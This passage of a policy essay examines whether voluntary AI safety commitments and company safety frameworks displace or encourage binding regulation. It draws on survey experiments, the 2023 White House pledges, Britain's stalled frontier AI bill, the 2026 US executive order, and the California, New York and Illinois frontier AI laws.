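Governments can also take the modest step by passing a light law. In six experiments published in 2019, behavioural scientists tested how this affects support for a carbon tax, which raises the price of fuel and electricity. The light alternative was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without restricting their choices. It would require electricity companies to put customers on a green energy plan unless they opted out.

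Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could adopt the carbon tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the green default, both or neither. Fewer people chose the tax when the default was available, even though they could have chosen both.

| Test | Support for tax without a default on offer | Support for tax with a default on offer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
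| Repeat with twice as many people | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| New experiment, with the tax's costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| As above, with a pension default instead | 44% | 44% |

The 8- or 9-point falls in the second and third rows were not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the 19-point fall in the fourth clearly was. The pension default, which would have enrolled workers in a retirement plan, did not affect support for the carbon tax. This suggests that participants treated the green default as a substitute for the tax because it addressed the same problem, and were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

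The order of the questions also mattered. In another experiment, 61 per cent supported the tax when they decided on it first, but only 43 per cent did when they decided on the default first. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the default. The pattern was similar among 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. Of those who considered the tax first, 76 per cent supported it, compared with 59 per cent of those who considered the default first.

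Many participants thought that the default would work about as well as the tax, although it would do much less to cut emissions. In the final experiment, the researchers told some participants that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions. Of these participants, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the default first without this explanation. Telling people that the government could use revenue from the tax to reduce other taxes had a similar effect. Neither message significantly changed support for the default.

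Like the green default, a disclosure law for frontier AI is cheap, hard to object to, and weaker than the alternatives. If legislators react to it in the same way, its sponsors could reduce crowding out by stating what the law leaves out, such as the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. This would probably not reduce support for the disclosure law.

The comparison is imperfect because voters would pay a carbon tax themselves, through higher prices, whereas only a few companies would need a frontier AI licence. Most voters therefore have less reason to look for a painless alternative to licensing, though legislators in a state that depends on those companies for jobs and tax revenue may have more. The carbon-tax decisions were also hypothetical, and the same team ran all six experiments.

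### How a radical demand affects a moderate one

A strict option can also affect support for a modest one. Social movement researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or damage the whole movement's reputation.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. In some versions its members held marches, and in others they blocked traffic and threw blood on meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

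When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on the researchers' scale. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, it rose from 69 to 73. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. In the first experiment, a radical goal alone had no significant effect on support. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which encourages comparison and may have exaggerated the effect of tactics.

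A group that campaigns for a pause in AI development through petitions and marches has a radical goal but moderate tactics. Judging by the animal rights experiment, such a group would not do much to make licensing look like a sensible compromise. More extreme tactics might, but they can also make people identify less with the movement. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments that found this effect, on movements including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump.

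Evidence from real protests is similarly mixed. In Britain, support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent around the time of Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway near London. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more strongly, but people who had little sympathy for moderate climate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policies. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about protests in Britain and the United States, and found that people who sympathised with a cause reacted more strongly to its tactics.

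These studies mostly measure support for organisations, which may not carry over to policies. The carbon-tax experiments are more directly relevant to the order in which to propose AI laws. They suggest that a legislator who proposes licensing before disclosure would lose little support for disclosure, but one who proposes disclosure first could lose a good deal of support for licensing.

### What the public wants from AI regulation

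Despite three years of voluntary standards, large majorities of Americans support strict rules for AI. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of adults in a June poll supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests. Eighty per cent supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system.

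These figures limit how much public support the standards can have displaced. If 89 per cent favour independent review now, the standards can have reduced that share by at most 11 percentage points. For the power to block a release, the limit is 20 points. But the standards could also have made people care less without changing their position. Only 45 per cent strongly supported the power to block a release, and the poll cannot show whether that share would otherwise have been higher.

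Voters also preferred compulsory arrangements to voluntary ones when pollsters offered both. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, also from June. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24.

In the same survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent did. Support for banning local data centres fell less, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

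This result could occur without anyone changing their mind, even though it looks like crowding out. A voter who likes standards best and no regulation least will choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second, just as the legislator in the earlier voting example judged a bill against its fallback. The survey made people pick one policy, whereas people in the carbon-tax experiments could choose both, and many still dropped the tax. The standards in the survey were mandatory and covered bioweapons and loss of human control, so the result does not show that a voluntary framework would draw as many people away from a ban.

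Many Americans distrust the AI industry's own proposals. In Verasight's poll, 43 per cent said AI companies had designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, 9 per cent said mainly to protect the public, 15 per cent said both equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. The Swiss referendum experiment suggests that such distrust limits crowding out, because a scheme must be credible to reduce support for a law by much.

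However, distrust does not necessarily create demand for a law, as the greenwashing experiment showed. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a similar result from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. People who distrusted technology companies were no more likely than others to support AI regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were. This suggests that campaigners may gain more by explaining the danger than by attacking the companies' motives.

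Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal emphasised safety or innovation, and gave authority to governments or technology companies. Proposals that emphasised safety had a 12-point advantage over those that emphasised innovation, about four times the advantage of government over company authority. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred company authority, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

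That is a much weaker preference for government than the American poll found. The international survey, unlike the poll, mixed authority with other features and did not focus on frontier AI. But if people care more about safety than about who provides it, an industry body that convincingly put safety first might satisfy many of them. This would be crowding out even if most still told pollsters they preferred a government regulator.

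### The missing experiment

Experiments have moved support for AI regulation in both directions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that information about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for a complete halt to AI development. Without that information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a ban.

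Neither experiment concerned a safety standard. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people still want a stricter rule after learning about AI companies' safety pledges.

A suitable experiment would divide participants at random into four groups. The first would read nothing about standards. The second would read that three frontier companies had adopted a safety standard, the third that every frontier company had, and the fourth that a state had passed a disclosure law. All four groups would then rate their support for a law making the standard compulsory, a licensing system and a pause. If the effect depends on how far a law goes beyond existing practice, reading about the standard should raise support for making it compulsory and lower support for licensing and a pause.

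The researchers could also tell half the people in the last three groups what the standard leaves out, to see whether this removes any crowding out, as it did for the carbon tax. They could let participants donate part of their payment to a campaign for licensing, so that supporting it would cost them money. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

Detecting a smaller effect requires many more participants. In the Walmart experiment, 3 points were about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, so the standard deviation was about 21 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people. With a standard deviation of 21 points, that is about 70 people per group for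 a 10-point effect and about 770 for a 3-point effect.

Four groups of 770 would be easy to recruit from the public but hard to recruit from state legislators. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, so more than two-fifths of them would have to take part. A realistic study of legislators could detect a 10-point drop but would probably miss an effect as small as those Kim and colleagues found among the public.

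## Voluntary commitments negotiated by governments

Survey experiments can show whether pledges change people's opinions, but not whether governments then gave up on stricter laws, which only the political record can show. The United States and Britain are the most useful cases because politicians in both countries were considering binding rules for frontier AI while their governments were collecting pledges from the companies.

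### The White House commitments of 2023

Senators were already discussing licensing in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, and publish each model's capabilities and limitations. The last two commitments were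 broader. The companies would research AI's risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that lagged behind the leaders could release a new model without following the commitments. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Neither version covered models already in use.

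None of the commitments let the government stop a release. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which suggests both sides expected some kind of law.

Part of what the companies had promised became compulsory within about three months, through an executive order rather than an act of Congress. On 30 October, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

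President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, against policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". Nobody cancelled the companies' pledges, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the voluntary commitments remained in place after the binding duties ended.

The pledges did not end interest in licensing. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it in the framework they published that September. The pledges may have reassured other members of Congress, but nobody appears to have documented a member who dropped support for licensing for that reason.

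Congress better explains why no general licensing system was created in 2023 and 2024. Presidents can use only the powers that Congress has given them, so licensing needed a new statute, which would have had to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. The change of government came too late to explain that failure, but it does explain why the reporting duties disappeared and why supporters of licensing then had no ally in the White House.

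### How far the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 signatories had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point if they found sufficient evidence.

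The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five therefore met, on average, about half of the indicators on this subject.

A zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scores may also give companies too much credit, because a company earned points even for things it would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report on how their conduct has changed.

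The companies that a frontier licensing law would mainly affect did better than the average suggests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Even so, poor evidence on security matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a rival government or criminal group that steals a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

Pledges that companies only partly keep are a poor substitute for rules, but they can still displace rules if legislators overrate them. In the earlier voting example, a voluntary standard worth 4 reduced the strictest law that could pass from 10 to 8. If the deciding legislator knew that companies kept only 53 per cent of their promises, she might value the standard at about 2.1 and accept a law of up to 9.9. (The share of indicators a company meets is only a rough guide to how much protection it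 provides.) Legislators had no such figures in 2023 and 2024. The White House had set up no monitoring of the pledges, and the first comprehensive scores appeared two years after the first companies signed.

### The Seoul commitments and Britain's missing bill

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because the companies promised to publish a document by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released safety frameworks around that date, according to Wildeford. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. This resembles a government's power to block a release, except that the company chooses the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it.

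Britain hosted the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosted the one in Seoul. A parliamentary committee had asked in August 2023 for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) reports that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, came a week after Bletchley and included no such bill. But the Conservative government had already set out its own approach to AI in March, and it preferred to work through existing regulators.

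Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* describes a February 2024 proposal by Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, to require companies to conduct safety tests, share the results with the government and say when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability.

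At first the voluntary agreements seemed to be leading to a law, as defenders of pledges would expect. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle said in November 2024 that the agreements were working but needed to be legally binding on the leading developers. The science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the bill would "build on" the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

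In the same speech, however, Vallance answered a question about mandatory safety testing by calling the voluntary model "the correct one", because it had made big companies want to come to the government's testing institute. In December, Kyle told lawmakers that developers would not face stricter conditions on testing once the voluntary arrangements became law (Hersey, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, 2024). Ministers were treating the voluntary agreements as the upper limit for the bill.

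This is the clearest British evidence of crowding out, although it concerns how strong the law would be, not whether there would be one. Even here, it is uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Kyle's plan of February 2024 was firmer about compulsory tests, but it did not include licensing either.

The government then delayed the bill. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that ministers feared a backlash from the new American administration. One source told The Guardian that the government had prepared a bill before Christmas 2024, but ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case AI companies took their work elsewhere. Both reasons would have applied even if no company had signed a pledge. In reply to another committee, the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would publish a consultation "shortly", according to SCL's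 *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill instead, according to Glitch's charity briefing *AI*.

On 4 June 2026, members of the House of Lords asked why the government had dropped its bill on frontier AI developers (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones called the bill a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation". Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, replied that AI has many different uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best. This is a reason to have those regulators oversee hospitals or banks that use AI, but it hardly explains dropping a bill about a few frontier developers. She also praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models with the companies' consent, but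 did not say that its work made a law unnecessary.

Lord Young noted that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to the institute for evaluation, and took this as a sign that companies already have a commercial incentive to be safe. Two other peers drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Lord Watson argued that a greedier company might not be so careful next time, and Lord Tarassenko wanted to establish the institute in law so that no future government could easily close it.

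### Principles before a bill

Pressure from Parliament continued in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator, bans on some uses of AI and prior approval for high-risk systems. The committee objected that no British regulator could test a system before its release or block that release, and that the AI Security Institute had no statutory power. Its inquiry covered AI in general, including deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, so the bill it wanted would have covered far more than frontier developers.

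The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference later that month that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary power supply and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but the state does not forbid the training.

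On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good.

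When MPs asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and that the government has no timetable for a bill. But he accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then.

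A postponed law usually still has a draft, a date or a condition for its return. Britain's bill no longer had a draft or a date by May 2026, when the King's Speech omitted it. Burnham announced his plan for global principles that September, after becoming prime minister, so the Compact cannot have caused the government to drop the bill, but it could prolong the delay. If the G20 agreed the Compact on schedule and ministers introduced a bill in the spring of 2028, nearly four years would have passed since Labour first promised one. The next general election must take place by August 2029.

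The Compact does supply a condition that addresses the reported reasons for the delay. A British law would be less likely to drive companies away or anger Washington if the United States had accepted similar principles. But American agreement is far from certain. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham presented his idea to the United Nations only hours after Trump had promised to resist limits on "super intelligence". If the talks fail and ministers still say that principles must come first, the Compact will have displaced the bill. If ministers legislate anyway, it will have delayed the bill by at most about a year and a half, counting from Burnham's September announcement to the end of 2027 and allowing a few months for drafting.

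### The American order of June 2026

The Trump administration had mostly played down AI safety until April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the limited release as the event that led the White House to change course.

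Trump signed the resulting order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also help choose those partners. Several news reports instead counted the 30 days back from public release, which may come later than the release to partners.

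The order would not have helped in the case of the imaginary company Tern, whose model gave a novice some help in growing a dangerous virus, because the classified test covers only cyber capabilities. If Tern's model could instead hack at an expert level, Tern could still have refused to share it, or shared it and then launched it against the government's advice.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops agencies from using the order as a legal basis for licensing, which is narrower than the explicit prohibition reported by the Washington Times (2026). Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the president could still use other powers, as he did ten days later with the export controls on two Anthropic models.

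Accounts of an earlier draft of the executive order differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. If so, a voluntary scheme replaced a compulsory one within weeks. But Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), citing The New York Times, says companies would have shared their models voluntarily, 14 to 90 days before release, in which case the White House only shortened the testing period.

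Opposition to the draft is enough to explain the change. Companies reportedly worried that a long review would delay their products. According to the Washington Times, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks were reported opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* notes that the White House also described oversight of AI models as "government overreach". The voluntary scheme was what remained after influential people objected to something firmer, much like the Clinton climate plan after the energy tax failed.

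It is unclear how many companies have joined. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026, but all five agreements came before the order. In July, the Financial Times reported that officials were in advanced talks with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others about release standards, according to The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*. The government does not appear to have published a list of participants since then, and the test is classified, so outsiders could not score this scheme as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments.

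### What the pledges helped to build

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that the commitments gave governments people and institutions they would not otherwise have had. Their best example is Britain's AI Security Institute. Baroness Lloyd said that it has tested more than 30 models and that its findings led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing.

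The institute has also strengthened the case for government action. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces part of the prime minister's evidence to MPs, in which Burnham quoted a letter from the institute. In the letter, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it described this as highly uncertain. Burnham cited the letter as one reason for seeking an international agreement, and said that people at the companies had also told him intervention was needed. The institute could hardly have given this warning with the same authority without years of access to the companies' models.

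But this access depends on the companies' goodwill. Vallance's defence of voluntary testing shows how that dependence can become a reason not to legislate, since a government may not want to risk losing the companies' cooperation. A law that guaranteed access would remove the problem, and Labour had promised one.

Pledges can also give politicians abroad a precedent to cite when they argue for stricter rules. Two days after Trump signed his order, Lord Taylor asked the British government to copy the voluntary American scheme and make it mandatory. Baroness Alexander also asked for compulsory testing, mistakenly believing that the United States already required it. The minister agreed to neither request.

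Wildeford adds that voluntary commitments can acquire legal force without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and often compares its conduct with what others in the industry do. If most frontier developers test whether their models can help someone make a virus, a developer that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it was careful. A claimant can use this argument only after somebody has suffered harm, and only where the practice is common enough to serve as a comparison. Because 11 of 16 signatories had not published sufficient evidence of how they secure model weights, a claimant would struggle to prove the industry's normal practice in that area.

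A company can also abandon a pledge with few consequences. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and formally dropped the promise in early 2025. Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments as a first stage of regulation, thinks they restrain companies only while governments and the public are watching. He also warns that airlines and their regulators had decades to turn good practice into law, and that there may be far less time to do the same for AI.

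## Company safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

Company safety frameworks are the voluntary measure that American legislators have most clearly turned into law. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring large developers to have one. In October 2023, the frameworks' designers and critics argued about whether governments would require them and whether that would help, and they made predictions specific enough to check.

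### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy (RSP), where "scaling" means using more computing power to build more capable models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended RSPs to the whole industry. As METR describes them, these policies state what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and offered RSPs as a first step that companies could take by themselves.

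Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, made the most ambitious case for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). In his scenario, companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities and resume only after meeting certain safety targets. At first they mostly need to test what a model can do, because a model that cannot carry out a dangerous task is safe even if it tries. The policies state that nobody yet knows how to prove that later models are safe.

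Governments then turn these promises into binding rules. By the time a model might be able to seize control from humans, researchers have learned to examine its inner workings well enough to rule that out. A company that cannot pass this examination must stop scaling until it can. This pause starts and ends on stated conditions, whereas Hubinger thought campaigners for a pause had not said what would end theirs.

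His political argument was that companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict conditions on models that did not yet exist. He also thought governments were good at handling cases where 80 per cent of an industry had committed to safety standards and the rest had not.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the research organisation where METR began, took a more cautious position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought very good RSPs might reduce the risk tenfold but still leave too much risk, so regulation would be necessary. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving officials information about existing practice, building up procedures and experience, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. If he had expected them to make regulation harder, he would have had "significant reservations".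 Where people were discussing voluntary RSPs, the most likely alternative seemed to him to be less action.

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, disagreed with both of them in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. Risk management normally starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic instead wrote in its first RSP that a model at a certain level was "unlikely" to be able to survive outside the company's control. Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

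Campos argued that without numbers, policymakers would struggle to tell a demanding framework from a lenient one. He expected companies to push hard for the lenient one, and policymakers to accept it because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress. He was describing crowding out, though he did not use the term. A weak framework would become law in place of ordinary risk management, and there would be little time to correct the mistake.

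In reply, Hubinger agreed that current RSPs were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was about whether early rules make better rules easier to pass later. He believed they did, and he expected opportunities to pass new rules to come in rapid succession as AI's economic impact grew.

| Author | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Companies promise to stop at set thresholds, and governments make this compulsory | Companies withdraw the promises, or laws leave them out |
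| Christiano | Frameworks make effective regulation more likely | Officials use frameworks as a reason not to regulate |
| Campos | Policymakers adopt a lenient version and do not strengthen it in time | Laws limit the level of risk, or legislators tighten them quickly |

### SB 1047, the strict bill that came first

California's first frontier AI bill was much stricter than the law the state has now. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when only a few companies had published a safety framework. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol similar to a company framework, protect each model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely.

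The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training. If Tern, the imaginary company from earlier sections, had spent $300 million on computing power, its first fine could have reached $30 million.

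OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which had written the first company safety framework, asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators narrowed that power in August, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had helped to weaken a strict bill, but had also made it easier to support.

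Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar concern about smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He accepted the need for safety protocols but wanted rules based on evidence, and he noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance.

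This message contains only slight evidence of crowding out. Newsom treated a government standard still in preparation as relevant to his decision, but he did not argue that company frameworks made a law unnecessary. His main objection does not explain the veto very well, because the law he signed a year later also applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. The difference is that the later law demands less of their developers. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors who rejected the earlier, broader AI bills generally saw them as too onerous for the industry.

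The history of SB 1047 supports Christiano up to the veto. Company frameworks did not stop legislators from passing a strict bill, and the bill's safety protocol used the same basic idea as the frameworks.

### The three state laws

Wiener returned with a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It has no release ban and no audit or shutdown requirement. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each developer's framework must cover alignment with national and international standards, internal governance, and the security of unreleased model weights. Developers must update the framework every year and, before releasing a new model, publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

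Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thirtieth of what Tern could have owed under SB 1047.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before California's bill became law. This version prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. CCIA, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would make developers liable for what other people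 did with their models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, amid concern that national companies would struggle to follow different state rules. They removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

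New York provides the strongest American evidence of crowding out. Its legislature had already passed the strict bill, so there is little doubt that legislators were willing to adopt it. California's lighter law, SB 53, then gave New York's governor a finished alternative. Without SB 53, she might still have vetoed or weakened the bill, because the industry opposed it and President Trump had just signed an order against state AI rules. But she could not have argued that New York should match California, and she would have had to write a different compromise.

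New York treated California's law as an upper limit, but about seven months later Illinois used it as a base to build on. The Illinois law, SB 315, copied much of the California and New York laws and added a yearly independent audit and confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws were intentionally coordinated.

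### What legislators kept, added and left out

The table compares the main provisions with what leading companies were already doing.

| Provision | Company practice | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new model | Usually, as a system card | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents to the state | None | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
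| Independent yearly audit | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, first due in 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Some promised to hold models back | Yes | No | Passed, then removed | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | No general practice | Yes | No | No | No |

The state laws took the framework and the model report from company practice. Their incident deadlines, fines, audits and whistleblower protections went further, because a company cannot fine itself or give its employees a legal right against it. But no state adopted a general duty to stop at a dangerous threshold, the part of the frameworks that Hubinger cared about most.

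California adopted a weaker form of Hubinger's proposal in SB 53, which passed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to stop is legally binding for as long as it remains in the framework. A comment posted under Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025 doubted that American law would enforce RSPs soon. SB 53 does enforce them in this weaker form, but the commenter was right about the stricter kind of law that Hubinger had in mind.

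The laws are the best evidence that frameworks crowd in regulation. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), an announcement of the policy's third version, that the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform the laws in California and New York and the European code of practice. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, agree that frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. The laws also resemble the frameworks so closely that it is hard to doubt that legislators borrowed from companies.

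But the fact that a law borrowed from company frameworks doesn't explain why it passed. If no company had written a framework, California might have passed nothing in 2025, which would make SB 53 a case of crowding in. Or the state might have based a law on the general risk management standards that Campos recommended, which ISO had already published, and SB 53 might then be a case of crowding out. The state's record favours crowding in, since legislators had just lost a strict bill and were looking for something the governor would sign, and a practice that companies already followed was an easy choice.

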